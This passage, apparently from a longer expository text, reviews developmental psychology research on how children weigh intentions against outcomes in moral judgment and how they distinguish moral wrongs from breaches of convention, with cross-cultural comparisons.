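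The task was hard for four-year-olds, so the absence of a gap at that age calls for caution. The researchers excluded any story on which a child failed the comprehension questions, which removed 28% of the four-year-olds' responses. Including these responses changed the four-year-olds' figures by less than 4 percentage points. The four-year-olds gave the same answer to both questions 84% of the time, compared with 74% to 80% for the older groups, so they were not simply repeating their first answer.

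Four-year-olds also gave intentions some weight, but no more when judging naughtiness than when judging punishment. Across both questions, they condemned accidental harm 59% of the time, compared with about 90% for deliberate harm in a separate check with simpler stories.

Judgments of accidents accounted for most of the change with age. When the accident story came first, older children condemned it much less often than younger ones did. When the failed attempt came first, about 70% of children condemned it at every age. This fits the two-process account fairly well. The two processes conflict over an accident, because there is harm without a bad intention, but they don't conflict over a failed attempt.

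If four-year-olds haven't yet developed the process that judges states of mind, there must be another reason they condemn failed attempts, in which nobody gets hurt. Cushman and colleagues suggest that small children react badly to certain kinds of act, such as pushing a person, even when the act fails. This reaction could lead a child to condemn an attempted push, but it wouldn't lead her to excuse someone who knocks a person over by accident. The evidence for it is mixed. The children in the dax experiment mostly accepted hitting an animal that liked being hit, but Weisberg and Leslie (2012) found that preschoolers mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt and never cries.

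The researchers also came up with the explanation after seeing the data, and had not predicted that only judgments of accidents would change. The pattern reversed for the second story each child heard. Judgments of accidents hardly varied with age, while older children condemned failed attempts much more often than younger ones did. The researchers think the first story drew children's attention to one feature, such as the broken mirror, and that children then judged the second story mainly by whether that feature was present. That is plausible, but they would need a new experiment to test it.

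### Which judgment changes first

Cushman and colleagues compare two explanations of how children come to excuse accidents. According to the constraint hypothesis, a child at first judges naughtiness and punishment largely by results. She then acquires a new concept of wrongness based on what the person meant to do. This changes whom she calls naughty, which in turn starts to limit whom she wants to punish. If she thinks the boy with the ball did nothing wrong, she has less reason to punish him.

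According to the parallel hypothesis, children's judgments of naughtiness and punishment change together because of a development outside morality, either a better understanding of other people's minds or better self-control.

The researchers tested these explanations in two ways, both using only the accident stories. The first was a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one change accounts for another. Older children wanted to punish accidents less often than younger ones did. If that was because they no longer thought such accidents were naughty, age should make little difference to punishment among children who gave the same answer about naughtiness. As predicted, judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, whereas judgments of punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. The figures were 75% and 28% when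 the researchers used only the first story each child heard. Under the parallel hypothesis, there should be no such imbalance.

The other test varied the order of the questions. If children's judgments of naughtiness limit punishment, asking about naughtiness first should make them more lenient. Of the children who answered the punishment question first, 52% wanted to punish the character who caused the accident, compared with 30% of those who had just said whether he was naughty. Asking about punishment first made little difference to judgments of naughtiness. 24% of children then called him naughty, compared with 27% when that question came first. The effect on punishment was clear among children aged 6 to 8, similar in size but less certain at age 5, and absent at age 4.

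The order effect is better evidence than the mediation analysis because the experimenters assigned the order at random. The mediation analysis compares different children at different ages, so it can't show that any one child changed their view of naughtiness first. Its imbalance may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because judgments of naughtiness changed more with age than judgments of punishment did. This alone makes it easier for naughtiness to account for the change in punishment than the reverse.

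### A new concept or a better grasp of minds

Cushman and colleagues interpret these results as differentiation within morality, in which children acquire a concept of wrongness distinct from deserving punishment. A child has to understand what the boy wanted and set aside her reaction to the broken mirror both to judge whether he is naughty and to judge whether he should be punished. If only these general abilities were growing, her two answers should change together, but they do not.

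This is a weaker case of differentiation than weight and density. In the preliminary check, four-year-olds always called a boy who deliberately broke a mirror naughty, but they wanted him punished only 70% of the time. The group was small, but the result suggests that four-year-olds don't treat "naughty" and "should be punished" as synonyms. They seem to lack a different basis for each judgment. As Smith and colleagues argued for weight and density, researchers would need several kinds of task to show that children have a single fused concept.

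The main rival explanation involves theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a boy who helps a teacher clear the tables and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. Children who didn't understand that the boy was mistaken were more likely to think he meant badly and to want him punished. These children may have cared about intentions as much as anyone but misjudged what he intended.

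Other psychologists emphasize self-control. In *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, Margoni and Surian (2016) point out that infants seem to take intentions into account, preschoolers seem to neglect them, and older children use them again. If infants already have the ability, preschoolers may just have trouble expressing it. The evidence from infants has weakened since the hill experiment failed to replicate, but Kupfer and colleagues describe supporting evidence from adults. While doing another demanding task, adults still recognize that an act was an accident but judge it more harshly.

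Making the task easier also helps young children judge by intention. In *Conceptual continuity in the development of intent-based moral judgment*, Margoni and Surian (2020) found that three-year-olds did so in a simplified task after practice in producing answers. They conclude that moral concepts do not change at around age four. Their result makes it less likely that three-year-olds lack any intention-based idea of a good or bad person, but it doesn't explain why older children use intentions more when judging naughtiness than when judging punishment.

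Ochoa, Rodini and Moses tested the rival explanation more directly in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (2022). In one of their stories, a boy finds a kitten in one container and a skunk in another. He wants to make a friend happy by giving him the kitten, but the animals swap places while the boy is away, so he hands over the skunk. In the opposite version, he wants to upset his friend with the skunk but gives him the kitten by mistake. In the first study, of 64 children, five-year-olds who understood the boy's mistake used his intention to judge whether he was mean or nice, but four-year-olds who understood it did not.

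The researchers then simplified the story to use only one box and tested 109 more children and 42 adults. This time, the four-year-olds who understood the mistake could also tell whether the boy was trying to be nice or mean. But when choosing between a punishment, a treat and nothing, neither they nor the five-year-olds reliably distinguished the well-meaning character from the ill-meaning one, though adults did so easily.

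Ochoa and colleagues take this as support for Cushman's view, because easier stories helped children judge intentions but did not help them decide on punishment. The support is only partial, because "Was he trying to be nice?" is a question about what the boy intended, and a child could answer it correctly without having any view about whether he did wrong. The punishment question also always came after the children had said what was really in the box, which may have drawn their attention to the result.

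### Changing the question

In the experiments with daxes and puppies, even adults mostly judged acts by their outcomes, which raised another problem for the outcome-to-intent shift. Nobes and colleagues point out that no child or adult in either study used intention alone to judge whether an act was okay. It seems more likely that the question was flawed than that people never complete the shift for judgments of wrongness. "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" sounds like a question about hitting, and a person can reasonably answer no while thinking that a girl who hit the dax by accident did nothing wrong.

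Nobes and colleagues therefore told four of the original stories, two about accidents and two about failed attempts, to 138 British children aged 4 to 8 and 31 adults. Each participant answered the original question for two of the stories. For the other two, they answered a question about the person: "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?" All participants also said whether the character should get into trouble.

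The original question reproduced the original result, with 96.3% of judgments following the outcome, but only 25.7% did with the new question. The table shows the percentage of judgments that followed the character's intention.

| Age | Original question about the act | New question about the person | Punishment, asked after the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3% | 54% | 55% |
| 5–6 | 6% | 71% | 53% |
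| 7–8 | 5% | 85% | 70% |
| Adults | 2% | 88% | 81% |

These figures refute the claim that children of six or seven judge people mainly by results. But they show a substantial change with age, since four- and five-year-olds judged by intention only about half the time.

The criticism also applies much less to the museum experiment, where the researchers asked whether the child in the story was bad and naughty. Piaget, too, asked which child was naughtier. The British figures resemble those from Boston. Among the youngest children, judgments of the person and of punishment followed intention equally often. Among older children, judgments of the person followed intention more often than judgments of punishment did, by 18 percentage points at ages five and six and by 15 at seven and eight. The constraint hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern, although the percentages depend on sorting answers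 from a five-point scale into two categories.

Nobes and colleagues interpret their results differently, for two reasons. According to the two-process account, outcomes should influence judgments of accidents more than judgments of failed attempts, but in their study they did not. In a related experiment, participants also relied more on intentions when they judged punishment before judging the person, whereas children in Boston had been more lenient about accidents when the punishment question came second.

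Some children may have been predicting what parents would do. Parents often see only the broken mirror and have to guess what the child meant. When participants' judgments of punishment followed the outcome, the researchers asked whether the parents should tell the child off if they found out what she had been trying to do. Four- and five-year-olds then switched to an answer based on intention 72% of the time, and adults 93% of the time. The question may have reminded participants that intentions matter, so we can't tell from their answers how many had been thinking about parents all along. But most of these children could use intentions when someone brought them up.

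A follow-up, *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, 2017), made the intentions harder to miss. Just before each judgment, the researchers asked participants what the character had tried to do, and corrected any mistakes. With this reminder, even four- and five-year-olds judged more by intention than by outcome. In a second experiment, the stories also said that the character had been careful, and the five- and six-year-olds' judgments of punishment became as intention-based as adults'. Their judgments of whether the person was good or bad were still less intention-based. This reverses the order in the constraint hypothesis, though the rating scales may be partly responsible. A child could call someone "just okay" without thinking hard, whereas the punishment scale had no such middle answer.

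The researchers mentioned carefulness because children may think that accidents are careless. A child who wants to punish a boy for breaking a mirror may still be judging his state of mind, if she thinks he should have looked where he was throwing. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson (2009), in *The influence of negligence, intention, and outcome on children's moral judgments*, tested 139 children and adults and found that intentions mattered most at every age, but carelessness also counted. In one story, a girl drops a puppy either because she is holding it with one hand or because it jumps although she is holding it securely. Preschoolers were more forgiving when the puppy jumped. Cushman and colleagues reply that a child might excuse the girl then because the puppy caused the fall, without considering whether she was careless.

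Children's assumptions about carelessness are hard to change. In the follow-up, about a third of the four- to six-year-olds said the characters had been careless just after hearing that they were careful. In the experiment that only reminded children of intentions, about a quarter of the four- and five-year-olds' outcome-based judgments of punishment came from children who misunderstood the character's intention. So some judgments that appear to be based on outcomes are based on mistaken beliefs about the character's care or intention. But the reminders and the information about care influenced adults as much as children, so neither explains why the age groups differ.

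Children judge less by outcomes as they get older. This work is consistent with that claim, which Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt accept, but it contradicts the stronger claim that young children mostly ignore intentions. It is less certain whether children also come to separate the concept of wrongness from the concept of punishability. The gap in Boston is good evidence that they do, and the British table also suggests it, but the laboratories' findings differ on which judgment changes first.

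Children don't seem to replace one value with another as they grow up, since four-year-olds already care about intentions and adults still care about results. The change is mostly in how much weight they give each, and perhaps in which judgments each affects. Margoni and Surian (2017), in *Children's intention-based moral judgments of helping agents*, studied 404 children aged 4 to 8 and found that they also came to judge helpers more by their intentions. Children gave credit for failed attempts to help at an earlier age than they condemned failed attempts to harm.

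### Intentions in other societies

Most of the children in these experiments lived in North America or Britain, where parents and teachers often tell a crying child that it was an accident. Children may judge by intention partly because these cultures teach them to.

Recent studies suggest that children elsewhere also judge by intention. Arini and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive and affective processes in children's third-party punishment*, tested 123 children aged 5 to 11 in Colombia and Spain. The children could punish people they believed had really been unfair or disloyal, rather than say what a character in a story deserved. They came to punish failed attempts more harshly than accidents, which suggests that judging by intention isn't just a way of talking about stories. But the comparison covers only punishment, so it doesn't show whether a new concept of wrongness came first.

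Children in several countries consider what a person knew, as well as what the person wanted, when they judge someone who caused a bad result. The medical education site Omnicuris summarizes a 2026 study by Gautam and colleagues of more than 400 children in India, China and the United States. Some characters chose to cause a bad result, some had no other option, and some had another option but didn't know it. From about age six, children in all three countries were more lenient towards the characters who didn't know.

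Children can apparently have an intention-based idea of wrongness without applying it equally to everyone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that children in a collectivist culture forgave someone who did harm by accident more readily than someone whose bad intention turned out well. The children tended to consider intentions when the wrongdoer belonged to their own group, and looked more at the outcome when the wrongdoer was an outsider.

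The clearest exception comes from the Yasawa Islands in Fiji. *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* reports that Yasawan participants, unlike North Americans, judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. Some Pacific societies have a norm, which anthropologists call opacity of mind, against speculating about what other people are thinking. When the researchers had participants think about thoughts before judging, the Yasawans judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. They probably already thought that intentions matter but don't usually focus on them when making moral judgments, since it seems unlikely that a short exercise gave them a new value or a new concept of wrongness.

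## Telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention

Adults tell children off for pushing each other, and also for coming to school in pajamas. Piaget and Kohlberg thought that small children take "wrong" to mean "forbidden" or "punished". If so, a small child should see both acts as wrong in the same way. Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, doubted this, and in the 1970s he devised a set of questions to test it, which psychologists now call the moral/conventional task.

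### The swing and the pajamas

The researcher tells the child two short stories. In one, a boy wants a swing that another child is using, so he pushes the child off. In the other, a boy comes to school in his pajamas. Most children say that both boys did something wrong, so the researcher then asks whether each act would still be wrong in different circumstances. Psychologists call the answers criterion judgments. Finally, the researcher asks the child to explain why each act is wrong.

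| Question | Typical answer about the push | Typical answer about the pajamas |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| What if the teacher said it was allowed? | Still wrong | Then it's okay |
| What if it happened at another school, with no rule against it? | Still wrong | Then it's okay |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It's against the rules |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains how researchers classify children's answers. A child treats an act as a moral transgression if she thinks it is wrong, would still be wrong with permission (which psychologists call authority independence) and would be wrong in other places and times. She treats it as a conventional one if she thinks it is wrong here but would be fine with permission or at a different school. Researchers use her reasons as a check. Turiel expected children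 to explain moral transgressions by harm, unfairness or rights, and conventional ones by rules, customs, orders or the need to keep things running smoothly. Questions about punishment don't count towards the classification, because adults punish both kinds of act.

Turiel took his criteria from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that a moral judgment must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, and Alan Gewirth had argued that no institution can cancel a moral obligation.

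*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition that credit preschoolers with an emerging capacity for moral judgment. In one example, children think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. Children also give the expected reasons when they talk to each other. For *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2017), researchers asked pairs of three-year-olds and pairs of five-year-olds to find and punish a rule-breaker. When the offence was putting a yellow toy in a green box, both age groups mostly justified the punishment by citing the rule about where yellow toys go.

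### What four-year-olds already know

Most children distinguish the push from the pajamas by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. This contradicts Kohlberg's theory, which predicts that children up to about six will accept both once the teacher allows them.

Nucci and Turiel write in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* that Turiel was originally studying the step from Kohlberg's fourth stage to his fifth, when people supposedly stop confusing morality with the norms of their society. He found that people who took this step were not learning to tell the two apart. Later studies found that four-year-olds could already do so.

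The result refutes the claim that young children have only one idea of wrongness, but it doesn't show that they learned to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by themselves. If adults respond to pushing by pointing at the crying child, and to wearing pajamas by citing the dress code, a child could learn the distinction from them.

Two-year-olds may distinguish the two kinds of wrong less clearly than older children do. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* reports a study in Munich that tested 93 children at two and a half and again at three and a half. The children watched puppets harm someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. The researchers recorded whether the children protested unprompted and whether they judged the act acceptable. At two and a half, children who judged one kind of offence strictly tended to judge the other strictly too,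 with a correlation of 0.78 between the two judgments. A year later the correlation was 0.30.

Children who protested more than others about moral offences at two and a half tended to do so a year later (standardized coefficient 0.403), but this was not true of protest about conventional offences (0.130). One reason may be that a game's sorting rule matters only during the game, whereas children have to deal with people being hurt every day.

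Piaget and Kohlberg may therefore have been right that children come to separate morality from convention gradually, though wrong by several years about when. But a high correlation doesn't prove that children have a single fused concept, since it would also appear if some two-year-olds said "not okay" to nearly everything and others said "okay". In *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments* (2012), Smetana, Rote and colleagues followed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, for a year and found that they distinguished the two kinds of offence on all the criteria at the first session. In Munich, however, children's early judgments of conventional offences predicted their later judgments of moral ones, which is surprising if the two develop separately, as Turiel argues.

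Turiel built social domain theory on these findings with Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana, Melanie Killen and others. Its central claim is that children construct three systems of concepts that develop separately, from different kinds of social experience. One system is moral, another is conventional, and the third is personal, covering choices that are nobody else's business.

Children can keep the same moral commitment and still change their minds about which domain an act belongs to. Nucci and Turiel report early results from a study of children and adolescents in four age groups, from 7 to 17. In one story, somebody on a bus drops a ten-dollar bill without noticing, and the main character, who is ten dollars short for an outing with friends, sees it fall. Eight-year-olds generally said the character had no right to keep the money because that would be stealing. More than half of the fourteen-year-olds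 said the character had a right to it. One boy explained that the money was "in nowhere land". By 16 or 17, most participants again said the character had no right to keep it.

The fourteen-year-olds still cared about other people. Virtually everyone at every age condemned unprovoked hitting, and when the passenger had a disability, nearly everyone said to return the money. The fourteen-year-olds also knew whose money it was. They seem to have been unsure whether picking up a dropped bill counts as taking it from someone, and therefore whether it was a moral matter or a personal choice.

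### From "it hurts" to "it's wrong"

Turiel also tried to explain how a child could discover, without an adult telling her, that hitting is wrong. Suppose she sees a boy push another child off a swing and hit him. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt, and considers why the boy did it. She then compares what happened with what would have happened if he had left the other child alone. Nobody would have been hurt, which seems better to her, so she concludes that people should not hit each other.

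The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several gaps in this account. It doesn't explain how the child knows that wanting a turn isn't a good enough reason, or why she prefers that the other child be unhurt. Even if she does prefer this, it doesn't follow that anybody ought to do anything. When a girl loses a race, it would have been nicer for her if she had won, but nobody infers that the winner did something wrong.

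A child can learn by watching that hitting hurts, but to conclude that hitting is wrong, she must already hold a commitment, something like "people shouldn't hurt each other without a good reason". Turiel's account explains how she applies this commitment to a new act much better than it explains how she came to have it.

Others have proposed sources for the commitment. The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues suggest that humans are born with a rough prohibition on harming others, which gives certain socially learned rules their special status. The philosopher Susan Dwyer compares children's moral knowledge to an inborn grammar. Nucci and Turiel reject such nativist readings of their work and point out that children have a great deal of social experience by the age of three or four. Sympathy might also explain part of the commitment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes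 that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, but being upset by someone's pain does not amount to thinking that whoever caused it did wrong.

The criterion judgments are easier to explain. If a child objects to the push because it hurts, the teacher's permission gives her no reason to change her mind, because it would hurt just as much. Wearing pajamas hurts nobody, so she has no objection once the rule is gone. The children who let people hit a backwards dax reasoned much the same way.

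### Harms outside the schoolyard

The philosophers whose criteria Turiel borrowed never agreed on what makes a judgment moral, so using his questions to identify moral judgments needs some defence. One defence compares this method with the way chemists found out what water is. They started with samples that everybody called water and looked for what the samples had in common. Likewise, psychologists can start with clear cases of moral wrongs and find that people treat them as wrong everywhere and regardless of what any authority says. The defence works only if these two judgments occur together across a wide range of wrongs.

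In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) doubted that they do. Almost all the harms in earlier studies were things that children do to each other, such as pulling hair, even in a study whose participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults about more grown-up harms in an online survey. Each participant judged two versions of one story. In six sets of stories, an authority allowed the act in one version and prohibited it in the other.

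| Act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other stories varied the time and place. Many participants thought it was acceptable to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Slavery in ancient Greece or Rome was acceptable to 11% of participants, and slavery in the American South was acceptable to 7%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that harmful acts do not reliably produce the moral pattern of answers.

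The figures have another possible explanation. Someone who believes that rough training protects soldiers who could later face a real interrogation will accept the abuse when the Pentagon permits it. If the Pentagon forbids it, she may object because the sergeant is defying orders, even though she still thinks the harm is justified. To refute Turiel, a study would have to find people who condemn an act because of the harm and then drop that objection once somebody in charge allows it. Researchers can't use yes-or-no answers to distinguish these people from those who object only to the disobedience.

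Turiel also limited his claim to harms with no strong considerations in their favor. The spanked pupil has been hitting other children, and many people, including Wainryb's participants, think that spanking does some good. Permission mattered less where such a justification is harder to find. Even when hair-pulling was allowed, 86% of participants said it was not OK.

Still, the survey is a good reason not to generalize from the swing example to every harm. Some participants excused slavery in the ancient world but not in America, and a sergeant's disobedience can't explain that difference. The survey also has weaknesses, since the participants were unpaid volunteers and the order of the two versions affected the answers in most of the stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether the moral pattern of answers identifies moral judgments.

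The task may also partly measure how bad people think an act is. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds by whether their wrongness depended on a rule, or by the reasons they gave for judging them wrong. If that result holds up, many of the earlier studies may have compared serious offences with trivial ones.

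It is also hard to tell from the task who cares about morality. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that ten imprisoned psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional offences, and some philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack a normal concept of moral wrong. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a modified version of the task in 2012, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores did no worse overall. Someone can evidently know which acts other people count as moral wrongs and still commit them without remorse.

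### Spitting in a glass

Kelly and colleagues looked for harms that people treat as conventional. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had looked for a breach of manners that people treat as moral. He thinks that children learn all their rules from other people, and that a rule seems special when breaking it arouses strong feelings. Seeing someone suffer or do something disgusting arouses such feelings, so he predicted that people would treat disgusting acts much like harmful ones.

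In one of the stories Nichols published in 2002, a dinner guest named Bill spits in his glass of water and then drinks it. Nichols asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants tended to say that it would still be wrong because it was disgusting. According to Kelly and colleagues, American children also thought such acts would be wrong elsewhere, though college students did not. In Nichols's second experiment, participants who were more easily disgusted thought the acts more serious and were less willing to say that the hosts' permission made them acceptable.

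In 2009, Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated Nichols's experiment and added a question he hadn't asked, which was whether Bill's behavior affected the other guests negatively. Most participants (71%) said it did, and they were more likely than the rest to say that he shouldn't spit even with permission. The researchers then gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the stories, so that thinking about Bill couldn't influence their answers to it. Only ratings of harm now predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a norm against it or in a country that accepted it. Disgust sensitivity no longer predicted either judgment.

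This is good evidence that Nichols's dinner guest was not a case of victimless wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence that harm explains the judgment, since people who already disapprove of spitting may look for someone it bothers. Nichols could also reply that the other guests suffer only because they are disgusted, so disgust still partly explains the judgment. Royzman and other colleagues later distinguished harms that depend on people's norms from harms that do not. The guests' distress would vanish if everybody at the table were used to spitting, but a push off a swing would hurt in any society.

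The survey by Kelly and colleagues also counts against a simple link between having a feeling about an act and judging it wrong everywhere. They asked about funerals at which mourners eat parts of their dead relatives, which presumably disgusts most internet users. 74% of respondents thought this was OK in a foreign culture, and 56% thought it was OK in Northern California.

Feelings seem to accompany the distinction from an early age. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game wrong. At every age, the participants' pupils responded differently to the two kinds of violation. But pupil size measures arousal in general, so we can't tell from it whether a feeling made the act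 seem wrong or a judgment of wrongness produced the feeling.

Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer explain these cases differently. In their view, people think that conventions can be changed, but only within moral limits. A host can decide that guests may eat with their fingers, for instance, but not that one guest may make the others feel sick. A head teacher can allow pajamas, but shouldn't order one boy to wear them so that his classmates will laugh at him. Someone who rejects the hosts' permission to spit may therefore understand that table manners are conventions, but think the hosts have gone beyond what they are entitled to change. Preschoolers already set another kind of limit, since they tend to think that only adults can change conventions.

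If this view is right, a "still wrong" answer doesn't by itself show that a person has a moral rule against the act. Researchers also need to ask, before she gives her verdict, how she thinks the change would affect other people. Otherwise they could explain almost any "still wrong" answer by supposing that she had some moral limit in mind.

### When an adult says it's wrong

None of this explains how children come to condemn acts that don't seem to affect anyone. Adults often condemn these acts, such as incest. Rottman and Young had argued that children must learn from other people that such acts are wrong, and Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, tested how easily they do.

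Researchers told 120 seven-year-olds about an invented planet and showed them 12 pictures of aliens doing odd things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. No picture showed a victim. The children said whether each act was "wrong" or "OK". A quarter of them only saw the pictures. Another quarter saw them in a room the researchers had treated with fart spray. The rest heard an adult call every act either disgusting and gross or angering and irritating.

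The adult's comments affected children's judgments, but the smell made no reliable difference. When the adult spoke of either disgust or anger, the odds that a child would call an act wrong were about three times as high as for children who heard no comment. These children condemned about four and a half of the twelve acts on average.

The children seldom gave the adult's comment as their reason. Only 6% of explanations in the disgust group mentioned that the act was disgusting or gross. Across all the groups, about half of the explanations for "wrong" answers said that the act hurt others, was unfair or got in somebody's way, although nothing in the pictures suggested this. Children gave the same mix of reasons whatever they had heard, so Rottman and colleagues think the children were probably making up plausible reasons afterwards.

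But the same mix would appear if children who called an act wrong had usually imagined some harm first, and the adult's disapproval prompted more children to imagine one. A seven-year-old who knows nothing about a planet might reasonably assume that an adult who calls something gross knows of a problem with it. The researchers allow for this possibility, and the experiment can't rule it out.

In a second study, 30 other seven-year-olds heard reasons instead of emotional words. An adult told them that an act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the aliens themselves or was weird. This time the children condemned about seven of the twelve acts. Harm to others and unfairness were more persuasive than the other two reasons, at least at first. Whether the reason suited the act made no difference. Children believed that painting one's face white hurts others as readily as they believed that filling a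 forest with cotton balls does.

Most of this is new information rather than a new value. If a child already objects to hurting people and learns from an adult that white face paint hurts people, the child should conclude that painting one's face white is wrong. The comments about weirdness are better evidence of a new commitment, because "this goes against how things are supposed to be" doesn't refer to a victim. But the experimenters did not ask whether the acts would be wrong on another planet or with permission, so the children may have seen some of the acts as breaches of alien convention.

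About three months later, 28 of the children judged the pictures again, with a different experimenter and no comments. They called 122 of the 336 acts wrong, down from 197. That was still more than the children in the first study who had heard no comments, so they were probably not just trying to please the adult in the room, though both groups were small and were tested at different times. Their explanations no longer matched what the adult had told them. Some of the children seem to have remembered that an act was wrong but forgotten why, which would make the judgment hard to correct. Telling such a child that face paint is harmless might not help if she no longer remembers that harm was the objection.

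### When everybody does it

Children can also learn norms by watching what people do, without hearing anyone praise or condemn it. In *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) tested whether children who learn that an act is common become more likely to think that people should do it. They ran two preregistered studies of 234 American children aged 6 to 9.

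*The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) describes a study in which 138 children each saw eight animated scenes. The scenes showed breaches of convention, such as talking in a library; considerate acts, such as clearing away one's lunch tray; precautions against COVID, such as wearing two masks; and mere preferences, such as writing with a red pen instead of a blue one. Half the children saw four of the five characters in each scene do the act, and the other half saw only one do it.

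Children who saw the common version had about three and a half times the odds of calling the act good and two and a half times the odds of saying people should do it. They were also somewhat more likely to say they would do it themselves. Children thought someone who talked in the library deserved more trouble when hardly anyone else was talking, and someone who left a tray behind deserved more trouble when most people cleared theirs. When the choice was between colours of pen or lunch tray, seeing what the majority chose had no effect or made children less inclined to choose the same.

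In the second study, children gave their views both before and after learning how common an act was, and their views showed no consistent change. This is a more direct test of whether children revise their beliefs, because it compares each child's answers with her own earlier ones. The result suggests that the effect is weaker than the first study implies, but children may also be reluctant to contradict what they told an adult a minute earlier.

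Even when how common a behavior is changes children's judgments, they may be responding to facts about its effects. One person talking in a silent library disturbs everyone, but one more voice among four hardly matters. A child who cares only about not bothering people should therefore be more lenient about talking when the library is noisy. With double masking, a child could instead take the crowd's behavior as evidence that masks work.

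None of the scenes involved one person hurting another, so these studies don't show whether children would come to accept hitting if everybody did it. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 2,671 adults were told how common various acts were. According to Deutchman's dissertation, people generally changed their views less about harmful acts than about fairness or conventions. Social domain theory would predict this, because a push hurts just as much where pushing is common. But participants did become somewhat more accepting of harmful acts when they heard that these were common, which suggests that their judgments of harm depended partly on what other people do.

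## The same distinction tested across cultures

Most children who have taken the moral/conventional task live in Western countries, where adults readily admit that a dress code could have been different. In a society where adults don't believe this, children might never learn to treat some rules as changeable. They might also see moral wrongs in acts that wouldn't bother an American child. Either result would challenge Turiel's view that children everywhere build their moral concepts from experiences of harm, unfairness and violated rights.

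### Chicken after a father's death

The anthropologist Richard Shweder made the first influential challenge. In 1987 he, Mahapatra and Miller compared orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they asked about a long list of practices, from forms of address and sleeping arrangements to wife beating and funeral rites.

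In one story, a man walks up to a sleeping dog and kicks it. The Americans and the Hindus both treated this as a moral transgression. In two other stories, an eldest son gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies, and a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with what the son and the widow did. The Hindus thought both acts were seriously wrong and, when asked questions much like Turiel's, treated them as moral transgressions. They treated hardly anything on the list as merely conventional.

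Neither the son nor the widow obviously hurts anyone, so Shweder and his colleagues argued that morality covers far more in Bhubaneswar than Turiel's definition allows. Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the Hindu participants did see a victim. Shweder himself had reported that they believed a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken the day after the father's death. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering.

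If Turiel and his colleagues are right, the American and the Hindu both believe that nobody should do a parent terrible harm for the sake of a meal. They differ over an informational assumption about whether the meal does any harm. An American who came to believe that his dinner would keep his father from salvation would presumably not eat it.

Researchers could also use the two-way test that Wainryb used for spanking here, by asking a Hindu participant to suppose that the father's soul is safe whatever the son eats. If he no longer objects, his objection depended on his belief about the soul. If he still says that a son must not feast so soon after his father's death, he has a commitment to honouring the dead that the Americans either lack or think less important. It would also help to know whether the belief in harm or the rule came first, because people who already forbid chicken during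 mourning have a reason to look for some harm that it does. This may have happened with the Malagasy belief that incest makes crops fail.

Differing factual beliefs explain the widow's case less well. Her husband's spirit suffers because he is offended, since he thinks she still owes him fidelity. An American could accept that the spirit exists and is miserable, and still think that a dead man has no claim over what his widow eats or whom she sleeps with. So the two cultures seem to differ in their values, about what wives owe husbands, as well as in their factual beliefs.

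The disagreement about the son is closer to a purely factual one than the disagreement over abortion, which is partly about whether a fetus has moral standing. The Americans in Chicago didn't think that eating chicken could affect a father's soul, but they presumably didn't think that the soul lacks moral standing.

But Turiel's reply holds only if a belief about harm, unfairness or rights lay behind every breach that the Hindus moralized, and they moralized many. An ingenious person could find a possible victim for almost any forbidden act, so it's important to ask the participants themselves whether anybody gets hurt.

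### Taboos without a victim

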